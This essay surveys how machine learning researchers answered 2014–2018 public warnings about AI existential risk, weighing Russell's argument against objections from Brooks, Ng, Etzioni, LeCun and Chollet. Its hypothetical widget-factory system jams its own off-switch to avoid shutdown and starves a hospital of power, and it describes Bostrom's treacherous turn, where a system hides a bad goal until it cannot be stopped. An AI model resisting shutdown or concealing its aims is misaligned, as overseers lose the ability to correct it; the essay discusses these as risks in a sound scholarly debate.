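# How machine learning researchers reacted to outsider warnings about AI risk, 2014 to 2018

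## Who gave the warnings and what they said

Between 2014 and 2018, several famous people who did no research on artificial intelligence (AI) warned the public that it might one day endanger humanity. The best known were the physicist Stephen Hawking; Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX; the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates; and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. They warned of existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They were mostly concerned about superintelligence, a machine far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task, which nobody had built. AI researchers reacted in very different ways, and it is not obvious whether the involvement of famous people helped or hurt the researchers who wanted to work on making AI safe.

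An outsider warning is a public statement that advanced AI may endanger humanity, made by someone who does not do AI research. A practitioner does AI or machine learning research, or builds such systems, for a living. Musk paid for AI research and Gates had co-founded a company that did a great deal of it, but both count as outsiders because neither did any himself.

Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs pick up patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules, was booming in 2014. Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* reported that Google had just bought the London laboratory DeepMind, that Facebook had set up its own laboratory, and that deep learning, which uses many-layered networks loosely modelled on the brain, had spread from Google to Microsoft, Baidu and Twitter. But in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom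 (2014) described the AI of the day as mostly specialised programs that played chess, ranked search results or transcribed speech.

### Older worries, some of them from inside the field

The worry was much older than the AI boom. In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species ..." (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

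The mathematician Norbert Wiener described a more specific problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal *Science* in May 1960. A machine plays a war game by rules that do not match what its country actually wants, and it wins on points at the cost of the country's survival. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, pairs that passage with another in which Wiener recalls the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until the boy nearly drowns.

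I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the idea of runaway improvement. In 1965, he pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Marvin Minsky, who was very much an insider in the field, made a similar point. In his example, which the standard AI textbook retells, a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build itself bigger computers.

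So outsiders did not invent the worry. What they brought to it in 2014 was an audience.

### The warnings, May 2014 to July 2017

On 1 May 2014, four scientists used the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a mind uploaded to a computer, to argue that people should not dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and that "it might also be the last". They saw autonomous weapons as the near-term danger, followed by economic upheaval. Their long-term concern was whether anyone could control the technology at all. They wanted more serious research on the subject, saying that little existed outside four non-profit institutes.

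Stephen Hawking wrote the article in The Independent with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Russell was a very senior AI researcher, but readers could easily have missed his involvement because the newspaper's editors named only Hawking in the headline, *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'*. TechRadar's editors also named only Hawking, and made Siri, Apple's voice assistant, the subject of the warning in their headline, *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*. The four had mentioned Siri only as an example of achievements that would probably pale beside what was coming.

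The article also came out of an existing network. Cambridge's Faculty of Philosophy (2014) noted five days later that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the four institutes the article named. Tegmark had co-founded another of the four, the Future of Life Institute. Hawking, the most famous of the group, got the headlines, but the group already included a leading AI researcher, Russell.

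Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September (Chen 2014, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*). Its central argument rests on two claims that Bostrom had already made in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine need not have wise or humane aims. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and keeping their goals unchanged, because these help achieve almost any goal. Bostrom credits the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro with pioneering work on this second idea. From these two claims, Bostrom concluded that most final goals, if pursued by a sufficiently powerful machine, would lead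 to the destruction of humanity. The stock example is a machine that maximises paperclips, which would have reason to stop people from switching it off and to use the atoms in their bodies to make more paperclips.

The argument does not require the machine to be evil. Bostrom gave no date, and when asked how long humanity had, he answered "Nobody knows". An editor still put "within a century" above an interview with him, and *Slate* ran an extract from his book under the headline "You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines". The *Slate* headline appears in *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat* (2014), a discussion thread on the site MetaFilter.

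In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), an academic review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Brundage found the case for catastrophic risk persuasive. He thought the book "hardly settles" whether one project could race ahead of all the others, and stressed that the argument holds even if highly intelligent machines are decades or more away.

Elon Musk was the most vocal reader of *Superintelligence*. He had already brought up *The Terminator* on CNBC in June 2014 (quoted in *The Future Threat of AI*, 2014). On 2 August he recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (reproduced in Metz, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, 2018). His best-remembered remark came on 24 October, at a conference for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department (Live Science, *Elon Musk: Artificial Intelligence Is Humanity's 'Biggest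 Existential Threat'*). An audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI. Musk replied that, if he had to guess, AI was probably the biggest existential threat. He said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, and compared AI developers to the man in the stories who is sure he can control the demon (transcript in The Daily Dot, *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*).

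Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote that Musk had spoken "in no uncertain terms", although Musk had hedged with "if I had to guess". Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns MIT students against 'summoning the demon' of AI* said he wanted regulators to prevent machines from "enslaving humanity", but those words do not appear in the transcript. The demon comparison in both headlines was Musk's own.

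Three weeks later, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier responded to Musk and Hawking in *The Myth of AI* (2014), summing up their position as "these things are an existential threat. They must be stopped." But Hawking and his co-authors had asked for research, and Musk for oversight. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had worked on AI risk for years, suggested in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) that both men's comments drew heavily on Bostrom's book. That fits Musk better than Hawking, whose *Independent* article appeared two months before the book.

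Hawking's most quoted warning about AI dates from 2 December 2014. The BBC had asked him about an upgrade to the software he used to speak, which involved a basic form of AI. Hawking said that primitive forms of AI had proved very useful, but that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race", because it might redesign itself ever faster while humans, limited by slow evolution, could not compete. The BBC dropped the "could" in the opening line of *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, which stated that efforts to create thinking machines "pose a threat to our very existence". The news agency AFP added a comparison with the *Terminator* films in Space Daily's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014).

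In January 2015, an open letter on research priorities appeared and Musk gave $10 million for safety research. At the end of the month, Gates took questions on Reddit, where one user asked how much of an "existential threat" machine superintelligence would be. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* prints his whole answer. Gates said he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to do many jobs at first without being superintelligent, which should be good if people managed it well. A few decades later, he said, their intelligence would be strong enough to worry about. He agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

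The questioner, not Gates, used the phrase "existential threat". The Week still titled its article *Bill Gates: Artificial Intelligence is a threat to humans*, and The New Daily titled its own *Gates warns of robot rise* (2015), though Gates's answer did not mention robots. The Week also reported that Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher at Microsoft, the company Gates co-founded, had said a few days earlier that he did not believe AI presented any great risks.

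Musk no longer hedged when he addressed a meeting of US governors on 15 July 2017. Asked whether robots would take everyone's jobs, he called AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", according to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*. He argued that regulators normally act after bad things have happened, which would be too late with AI. He also said companies could not solve the problem themselves, because a firm that held back while its competitors built AI would be crushed, so somebody had to slow all of them at once.

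Musk's warning was strong enough to quote in a headline without exaggeration, as Morris (2017) did in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face as a Civilization'*. A report from the radio network NPR, published by KPBS as *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017), makes a subtler mistake when it has Musk calling AI "the scariest problem". In the transcript, he says this right after predicting that robots will do everything better than people and admitting that he does not know what to do about it, so he was most likely talking about jobs.

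### The argument in Russell's form

The strongest version of the case available to practitioners came from a colleague, Russell, who wrote it in November 2014 as a reply to Lanier. His argument doesn't depend on demons, consciousness or evil intent. AI researchers try to build systems that make high-quality decisions. A human designer supplies a utility function, which states the goal numerically, and the quality of a decision is how well its expected results score on that function. Russell then explains in three steps how this can go wrong.

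1. The utility function may not match human values, which are very difficult to pin down.
2. Any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself in existence and to acquire physical and computing resources, because both help it succeed at its assigned task.
3. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the result may be very bad.

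A small example shows how the third step works. Suppose a system runs a widget factory that shares 100 units of power with a hospital. Each unit the factory uses yields 5 widgets, and the hospital needs 20 units. A manager who cared about both would leave the hospital its 20 units and make 400 widgets with the other 80. But suppose the designers told the system only to maximise widgets. The best-scoring plan would then give the factory all 100 units and make 500 widgets. The system would choose this plan without any hostility towards the hospital, because the hospital's power supply does not count towards the score.

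The designers can patch this by requiring *h* to be at least 20. If there is also an exhaust filter with settings *f* from 0 to 10, and each step uses 2 units of power, output becomes 5 × (80 − 2*f*), or 400 − 10*f*, and the best plan switches the filter off. Any other variable the designers forget will also be set to an extreme if it competes with widgets for a scarce resource. The second step makes the problem worse. Switching the system off would cut output to zero, so a system that can predict this has the same sort of reason to prevent the shutdown.

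Russell's qualification "often" matters. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that the claim is less clear when the objective asks only for some ordinary value. A target of exactly 300 widgets needs 60 units of power and leaves the hospital 40, although a system designed to meet that target with near certainty might take the other 40 as a reserve. *AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that extremes follow only if the system has perfect information about its environment, which no real system has. This seems to me to dismiss the problem too quickly, because uncertainty might well make a system careful about its widgets, but it does not put the hospital into the objective.

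Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* that the argument does not assume that human-level AI is coming soon or that machines will "wake up" and turn malicious. He conceded that Russell's points alone do not establish a serious existential threat, because the technical problem might look easier after a few more decades of research, or governments might cooperate as they did over the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

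Russell's remedy was different from Musk's, too. He wrote that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, and that such regulation seemed infeasible and misdirected. He wanted researchers to change their own goal from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". Eight years later, Russell (2022) still argued for this in *If We Succeed*, proposing that designers give up fixed objectives and build machines that are uncertain about the true one. A practitioner could therefore agree with Russell about the problem and reject nearly everything Musk said about it.

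### Acceptance, priority and respectability

Asking whether the famous endorsements helped or hurt is too coarse, because the question combines acceptance, priority and respectability. Acceptance is whether practitioners think the argument for risk describes a real and important problem. Priority is whether they think the problem deserves more work now, compared with other problems. Respectability is whether they can work on it openly without harming their reputation or career.

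A practitioner can accept Russell's whole argument and still not make AI safety a priority. The case for starting now also depends on how long the safety work will take, and Muehlhauser's article says that making smarter-than-human AI safe will probably take several decades of research and coordination. A practitioner who expects superintelligence in fifty years can leave the problem to the next generation if they think the work will take ten years, but has to start at once if they think it will take fifty.

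A famous endorser might bring money and attention that make AI risk a possible career, while the *Terminator* pictures that come with the attention make colleagues wince. By June 2018 there were signs that the topic's respectability was changing separately from researchers' beliefs, though Metz quotes individuals and gives no measurements. Allan Dafoe, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, told him that one could now discuss the risks of AI "without seeming like you are lost in science fiction". Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, had insisted that spring that among AI scientists the case for worrying now about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument". Both could have been right, since Dafoe was describing what people could say in public and Etzioni what his colleagues believed. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, thought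 Musk's views were extreme but still wanted researchers to prepare while things were calm.

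## Published rebuttals about the technology

Etzioni called the case for worrying about superintelligence a fringe argument, meaning that few of his colleagues accepted it. Practitioners had been publishing their reasons for rejecting it since late 2014, mostly in blog posts and interviews. Some thought superintelligence was too far away to matter. Others argued that machines have no will of their own, or that AI could not improve itself in a runaway process. Andrew Ng, one of the best-known deep learning researchers, added that he did not know how to work on the problem productively. These objections often appear in the same essay, but a good answer to one may not answer another.

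### Too far away to worry about

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, wrote the fullest version of this objection. His essay in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), which first appeared on the blog of his next company, Rethink Robotics, runs roughly like this:

1. A malevolent AI would need intentions, a direct understanding of the world, better physical dexterity than people have, and enough insight into people to outwit them.
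2. Deep learning supplies none of these. A network can learn to pick out pictures of cats without any grasp of what a cat is, and it has no goals.
3. Faster computers will not close the gap, because each missing ability needs new ideas, and those take a very long time to find.
4. A malevolent AI is therefore most likely centuries away, and worrying about one now is a waste of time.

Brooks took much of his evidence from machines he knew well. A Roomba finds its way around furniture and circles over dirty patches, but it cannot distinguish a person from any other obstacle. Aircraft had flown for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch as birds do.

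Brooks (2017) accepted that human-level AI was possible in principle but thought other people expected it too soon. He wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, which was true in 2017 but soon changed. He also noted that biologists had known the wiring of a small worm's 302 neurons for about thirty years, yet the project to simulate the worm was less than half finished. He warned against projecting recent progress forward, using the iPod as an example. Between 2003 and 2007, the storage in a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes to 160. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256 because customers had stopped asking for more once their music fitted.

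Ng had built AI at Google and was working at the Chinese search company Baidu when Splinter interviewed him in the spring of 2015 for *The case against killer robots*. He said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars, which might be a serious problem in hundreds of years. As evidence, he cited machine translation programs, which had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in existence, far more than any person could read, and still translated much worse than people. Ng concluded that people learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

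Other practitioners gave quite different timelines. Jeff Dean, who led Google's deep learning team, said he was not worried for some 40 years. Castellanos (2017), in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*, reported that Yann LeCun, Facebook's director of AI research, also thought in terms of decades. Etzioni made the boldest estimate in a December 2014 essay, which The Dragon's Tales' *TIme to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014) reprints at length. He wrote that "full artificial intelligence" within 25 years was far less likely than an asteroid annihilating humanity. If impacts like the one that killed off the dinosaurs 66 million years ago came once every 66 million years, the chance of one in any 25-year period would be about 1 in 2.6 million, and Etzioni put AI well below that. He pointed out that existing programs could not pass a fourth-grade science test, which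 shows that the field was at an early stage but comes nowhere near supporting such odds.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that it would be little comfort to learn that human-level AI was 200 years away if safe human-level AI was 250 years away. Security research usually lags behind new capabilities, so safety work would need a head start to be ready first.

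Bensinger also noticed that Brooks had undermined his own estimate. Brooks cited a study of 95 predictions about human-level AI by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who found that experts did no better than non-experts and that people tended to expect it in 15 to 25 years no matter when they were asked. Brooks took this to mean that everyone was guessing. He then predicted that, with spectacular luck, the next 30 years would bring an AI with the intentionality of a lizard. Sotala commented that if nobody knows, nobody should be confident in either direction. Bensinger compared Brooks to someone in 1850 looking back on a long history of failed flying machines. That person would have had good reason to doubt that a working one was near, but no reason to be sure it was centuries off.

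Russell had made a similar point with an example from physics in his reply to Lanier. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, a leading expert on radioactivity, warned people not to expect power from the transmutation of atoms. The next day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction, and by March 1939 he was demonstrating fission in uranium. One case picked with hindsight proves little about AI. But Brooks thought AI still needed new ideas, and he conceded in 2017 that nobody had seen the success of deep learning coming. If he was right, nobody could rule out another surprise.

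A reader of Brooks's 2017 essay objected that people could use similar arguments to dismiss global warming. Brooks responded that warming had data behind it, whereas there was no evidence at all that superintelligent machines were possible, and that people who took every imaginable disaster seriously would be frozen by fear. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, later drew parallels between doubts about AI risk and other kinds of scientific scepticism, but Brooks was right about this difference, because climate sceptics were rejecting measurements and nobody in 2017 had any measurements of a superintelligence. Still, his answer fits poorly with his belief that human-level AI is possible. It would be odd if machines could match human ability but never exceed it.

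The distance objection is therefore only about priority, since a danger 200 years away is still a danger. Even then it is incomplete, because neither Brooks nor Ng estimated how long the safety work would take. Dean's 40 years is roughly the "several decades" that Muehlhauser expected the work to need, so anyone who believed both of them ought to have started immediately. The same applies to anyone whose best guess is 200 years but who allows a 5% chance of 40. The objection is much stronger against the claim that the AI systems of 2015 were themselves dangerous, but Bostrom and Russell had never said that.

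### Intelligence without a will

The main argument of *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), by Etzioni of the University of Washington, is that the popular dystopian vision of AI wrongly "equates intelligence with autonomy". Etzioni argued that a machine could threaten people only if it formed its own goals, and that intelligence does not give it any. He cited computer viruses, which are autonomous but not intelligent, and IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but has no autonomy. He concluded that AI will remain a tool, and compared expecting it to pursue its own purposes to expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. He also thought the fear was harmful, because restrictions on AI could prevent advances that would save lives.

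According to an article quoted on the French site Parlons Futur, LeCun similarly told the BBC that there would be no *Terminator* scenarios because nobody would build robots with human drives such as hunger, reproduction and self-preservation. Russell objected to this in the same article.

Etzioni was right that being intelligent does not give a machine its own goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. The problem is the premise that a dangerous machine has to invent its goals, because in Russell's argument the designer supplies the goal and the danger comes from how the machine pursues it.

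The widget factory shows why no drive is necessary. The system's only objective is to maximise widgets, and with all 100 units of power it makes 500 a day. Suppose that each morning there is a 10% chance that the staff will switch it off until the next day. Its expected output is then 0.9 × 500, or 450 widgets. If it could jam the switch using 2 units of power, which would otherwise make 10 widgets, it would make 490 for certain, so it jams the switch. Nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation, so LeCun's premise is true of this system, but it still resists being switched off.

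The example assumes that the system can predict what the switch does and can jam it. A calculator can do neither, which is why Etzioni's comparison seems so convincing. It returns an answer and stops, whereas Russell was worried about systems that choose actions by predicting their results. Etzioni would have a strong case if people built only AI that works like a calculator, but Bensinger pointed out that there are economic incentives to make AI more powerful and more general. A company that wants a self-driving car, for example, needs a system that acts.

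Several practitioners also rejected the idea that machines would become conscious. Ng told Splinter that most people he talked to did not think they were on a path to sentience. Etzioni quoted the philosopher John Searle's remark that "Watson doesn't know it won *Jeopardy!*" That may well be true, but the risk does not depend on whether machines are conscious. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, presumably did not know it had won either. As Bensinger put it, someone whose life depended on beating Deep Blue would care how good it was at winning, not whether it really counted as a chess player.

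In May 2015, Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* quoted Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, who called it unrealistic to predict that computers would suddenly wake up and turn on people. But he was concerned about trading algorithms crashing the economy and power grids overreacting to fluctuations. Bensinger cited a real case of this kind from 2012, when faulty trading software at Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost $440 million. The software efficiently did something its programmers had not intended. Littman's view was closer to Russell's than his dismissal suggests, since both described automated systems that do great damage without malice.

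Lanier argued that society has to control what he called actuators, the parts that act on the physical world, whether or not an AI directs them. His example was cheap assassination drones, which he said would do the same harm whether terrorists or an algorithm sent them out. This is sensible advice about drones, but it is less helpful for a system that can use whatever equipment is already there, because nobody can keep actuators away from a system that people have already connected to the power grid. Russell had stressed that a capable decision-maker could be connected to billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure.

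In 2017, Brooks attacked the paperclip example, arguing that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the trouble it was causing. That seems right, but the program in the example need not misunderstand anything. The factory system might predict the hospital blackout to the minute and still make 500 widgets, because its objective does not include the hospital. Brooks also has to assume that a system that understands what people want will act on it. That could be true of some designs, such as a system that learned its goals from people the same way it learned everything else. But he did not argue for this assumption, and most of his disagreement with Russell is about it.

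LeCun's argument about engineers' competence was better than his argument about drives. In a question-and-answer session on Quora, he said that an AI catastrophe was not impossible but that "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen" (City A.M., *Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity*). He developed the idea in a Facebook post, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in full in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. Disaster, he wrote, would take many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. He was arguing, in effect, that anyone skilled enough to build a superintelligent machine will also be skilled enough to give it sensible objectives and safeguards, so a catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

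LeCun labelled the post as not really serious, and it is partly a joke. He suggested that if somebody built a malevolent general AI, others could build a specialised AI solely to destroy it. Muehlhauser ignored the joke and replied that he did not know anyone worried about malevolent AI. He said people were worried about ordinary goals that lead a machine to do harm along the way. He also agreed that the danger was probably a few decades off, and noted that LeCun wrote as though they disagreed about this.

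Muehlhauser's reply doesn't fully answer the point about stupidity, which applies to careless goals as much as to malevolent ones. But competent engineers sometimes give machines the wrong objectives, as happened at Knight Capital. Brooks himself mentioned advertising systems that keep showing people flights to a city after they have already bought a ticket, which he blamed on "poorly designed evaluation functions". People tolerate such mistakes because they can correct them afterwards. LeCun's argument holds as long as that remains possible, and the jammed switch is an example of how it might not. Cars have brakes because engineers developed them. Even if LeCun was right that superintelligent machines would come with good safeguards, somebody would still have to design those safeguards, which is what the advocates of AI safety research were asking for.

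### No runaway self-improvement

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion was the part of the story that practitioners found easiest to mock, and François Chollet, a Google engineer who created the deep learning library Keras, wrote the best-known case against it. The title of his 2017 essay was *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, quoted it at length and replied passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet's argument has four premises:

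1. Intelligence only exists in relation to particular problems and surroundings, so there is no general ability for a machine to keep increasing.
2. Extremely intelligent people do not gain extreme power, which suggests that people's circumstances hold them back more than their brains do.
3. No individual can build an AI more intelligent than a person. Civilisation will do it over a long period, so no single AI will be able to design a better one by itself.
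4. Systems that improve themselves, such as science, run into bottlenecks and end up progressing at a roughly steady rate.

He concluded that AI will go on improving as part of civilisation, without an explosion.

Chollet argued that there is no general intelligence by citing the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method does better than chance across all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought it a bad sign that anyone would use such a trivial result to infer limits on AI.

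Yudkowsky explained the flaw with coin flips. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, the next flip is still fifty-fifty after a thousand heads in a row, and no method can beat guessing. But real coins can be biased, and Laplace's rule of succession estimates the bias from past flips. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it puts the probability of another head at (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2). That is 1/2 before the first flip, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and 151/227, or about two-thirds, after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule can learn any fixed bias, whereas a program that always answers 73% is right only for a coin with that bias. If heads and tails alternate, however, the rule's estimate stays close to 1/2, while a person soon spots the pattern.

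Some methods are therefore more general than others in any world that has patterns. The theorem gives equal weight to worlds without patterns, so it doesn't set a limit on machines in our world. If it did, it would also mean that people cannot be more generally intelligent than chimpanzees.

The premise about highly intelligent people is weak for a related reason. All human brains are about the same size and speed, so the careers of geniuses are weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything people had learned about it. Its success is also evidence against the idea that a single system can never overtake the accumulated work of a civilisation.

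But Go has exact rules, and a computer can play millions of practice games quickly, whereas a machine doing science might have to wait for experiments. Yudkowsky allowed for some of this. He guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but had no new experiments in physics or biology to draw on, progress might be only 50 times faster, which would still fit fifty years of AI research into one year.

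The two sides were closest on whether progress is steady. Yudkowsky said that a graph of world economic output refutes the claim that self-improving systems never grow exponentially. But he broadly agreed that science had not sped up in recent decades, which he blamed on bureaucracy. The theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, thought that science was accelerating, because it produces tools such as computer simulations that lead to more science. He agreed with Chollet that individual genius matters less than people suppose, and he disliked comparisons between computers and a new species, but he thought there was a "nontrivial chance" of creating a technology that might eventually destroy humanity.

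Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds 10 points on some scale of ability, and each later round adds *r* times as much as the one before. Chollet's argument about bottlenecks amounts to a claim that *r* is less than 1. In that case the gains shrink and the total approaches 10 / (1 − *r*), which is 20 points when *r* is 0.5 and 100 points when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Chollet gave examples from science, military empires and investing, but nobody had measured *r* for AI systems that design other AI systems, so "impossibility" was too strong a word. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a later analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, treats both explosions and gains that soon stop as possible. Even gains with a limit could be worrying if the limit is high enough, since at *r* = 0.9 the total is still ten times the first gain.

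Chollet had a good case against anyone who thought an intelligence explosion was certain. But even if he had been completely right, the risk would have remained, because none of Russell's three steps involves self-improvement. A machine that people built slowly over fifty years could also have the wrong objective.

An intelligence explosion would change how much warning people get. Brooks argued in 2017 that progress would be gradual enough that superintelligence would not take anyone by surprise. He wrote that annoying and grumpy machines would come first, then belligerent ones, long before any evil ones, so people would have plenty of practice. Bostrom had already described how that practice could mislead them, in what he called the treacherous turn. A system with a bad goal has reason to behave well for as long as people can still shut it down, so its good record would prove little. Gradual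 progress is still better than a sudden jump, because it gives people more chances to catch a system that hides its aims badly.

### Nothing useful to do yet

Ng also told Splinter that evil AI was so far away that "I don't know how to productively work on that". The objection that such work would be unproductive is separate from the objection that the danger is distant, and it doesn't imply that the danger is imaginary. It depends on the premises that human-level AI will need significantly different algorithms from those of 2015, and that nobody can do useful safety work on a system without knowing how it will function. If both are true, researchers should spend their time on nearer problems, and Ng named the loss of jobs to machines as the bigger worry.

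Readers of LessWrong disagreed about how to interpret Andrew Ng's statement. One post there, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI), originally had "disses" in its title, which the poster changed after readers complained. One reader argued that Ng's statement seemed accurate even to somebody who had looked into the subject, given what people normally mean by productive work. Another answered that nobody compares a problem with overcrowding on Mars unless they think it absurd to work on it. The interview supports both readings, since Ng meant his example to sound silly but claimed that the problem was intractable for the time being. Russell has since offered a different comparison, in which people plan to move humanity to Mars without working out what they will breathe there, a problem that, unlike gradual overcrowding, they would have to solve before landing.

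The blogger Scott Alexander argued for starting AI safety work immediately. The LessWrong post *SSC discussion no time like the present for AI safety work* lists his premises: humanity will eventually build human-level AI and later AI far beyond that level, people's survival will then depend on whether its goals match theirs, and useful work on this problem is already possible. Ng could have agreed with all of these except the last, so the dispute was about whether useful work was possible yet.

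The LessWrong post *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us* points out that in 1994 Etzioni co-wrote what became one of the most widely read mainstream AI papers on long-term safety. Bensinger cited cryptography, where researchers had made progress on codes that could withstand quantum computers long before anyone had a quantum computer able to break the existing ones. Despite his doubts about how people discussed AI risk, Barak wrote that researchers can and should try to verify that computer systems, whether Windows 10 or an AI algorithm, stay within certain limits.

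The cryptography example is an imperfect match. Cryptographers already had a mathematical description of what a quantum computer could do, and nobody had a comparable description of a superintelligent machine. Ng's doubt was reasonable to that extent, and some of the safety work of 2015 might well have been irrelevant to the systems people eventually built.

In 2017, Brooks made a more specific complaint about the hope of proving mathematically that an AI's goals match human ones. He called it vain, because large teams working for years could not prove that a 1,000-line program was safe from hackers. He added that people had lived with horses for thousands of years without proving any theorems about them. This is a serious problem for Russell's goal of "provably aligned" AI, but it does not show that all safety work is hopeless, because engineers make aircraft and medicines safer through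 testing and monitoring as well as through theory. People also spent a very long time breeding and training horses, and horses can't redesign the systems used to contain them, as an AI might.

Ng's objection is the hardest of the four to dismiss because it was partly about what he personally knew how to do. That was a fair reason for him to keep working on speech recognition, but it is a much weaker reason for the whole field to ignore the problem, since someone has to do the early and possibly wasted work of finding out what would be productive.

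LeCun's position was milder than his jokes about the apocalypse suggest. A reader discussing Ng's interview summarised a video in which LeCun said that human-level AI was not near, but agreed with Musk that it would raise important issues when it arrived. LeCun thought people should talk about the risk but not act on it yet, because there was some risk, but less than the public believed. He accepted the risk but gave it low priority, a position very far from that of Brooks, who in 2014 called worrying about intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering".

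## Complaints about unqualified speakers and press coverage, and studies that test them

When Brooks called the worry "pure fear mongering", he was criticizing the people who spread it as well as their reasoning. Other practitioners complained that the famous speakers did not work in AI, that they frightened the public and might provoke regulation or a collapse in funding, and that they drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. These complaints could all be true even if Russell's argument were sound. Several are about what newspapers printed and what the public came to fear, which researchers can check by counting articles and running experiments.

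### "They don't work in AI themselves"

Brooks told TechCrunch on 19 July 2017, four days after Musk's speech to the governors, that the people raising the alarm had in common that "they don't work in AI themselves". Calo (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, cited the remark to support his claim that warnings of an AI apocalypse came "almost exclusively" from people with no work experience in the field, such as Musk, Hawking and Bostrom. Ryan Calo was himself a law professor at the University of Washington, not an AI researcher, and his paper was a guide to the legal and policy questions that AI raises.

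Calo's claim is roughly right about the most famous warnings, but he qualified it. In a footnote he counted Russell among a "handful" of AI experts who shared the worry, and he wrote that he had attended several events where established computer scientists voiced some version of it.

He also joked that Bostrom must be wrong about something. He wrote that Bostrom has argued that people are probably living in a computer simulation created by their distant descendants, but if AI kills everyone, there will be no descendants to create it. The joke misdescribes Bostrom's argument. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued only that at least one of three propositions is true, one of which is that humanity will very probably die out before it can build such simulations.

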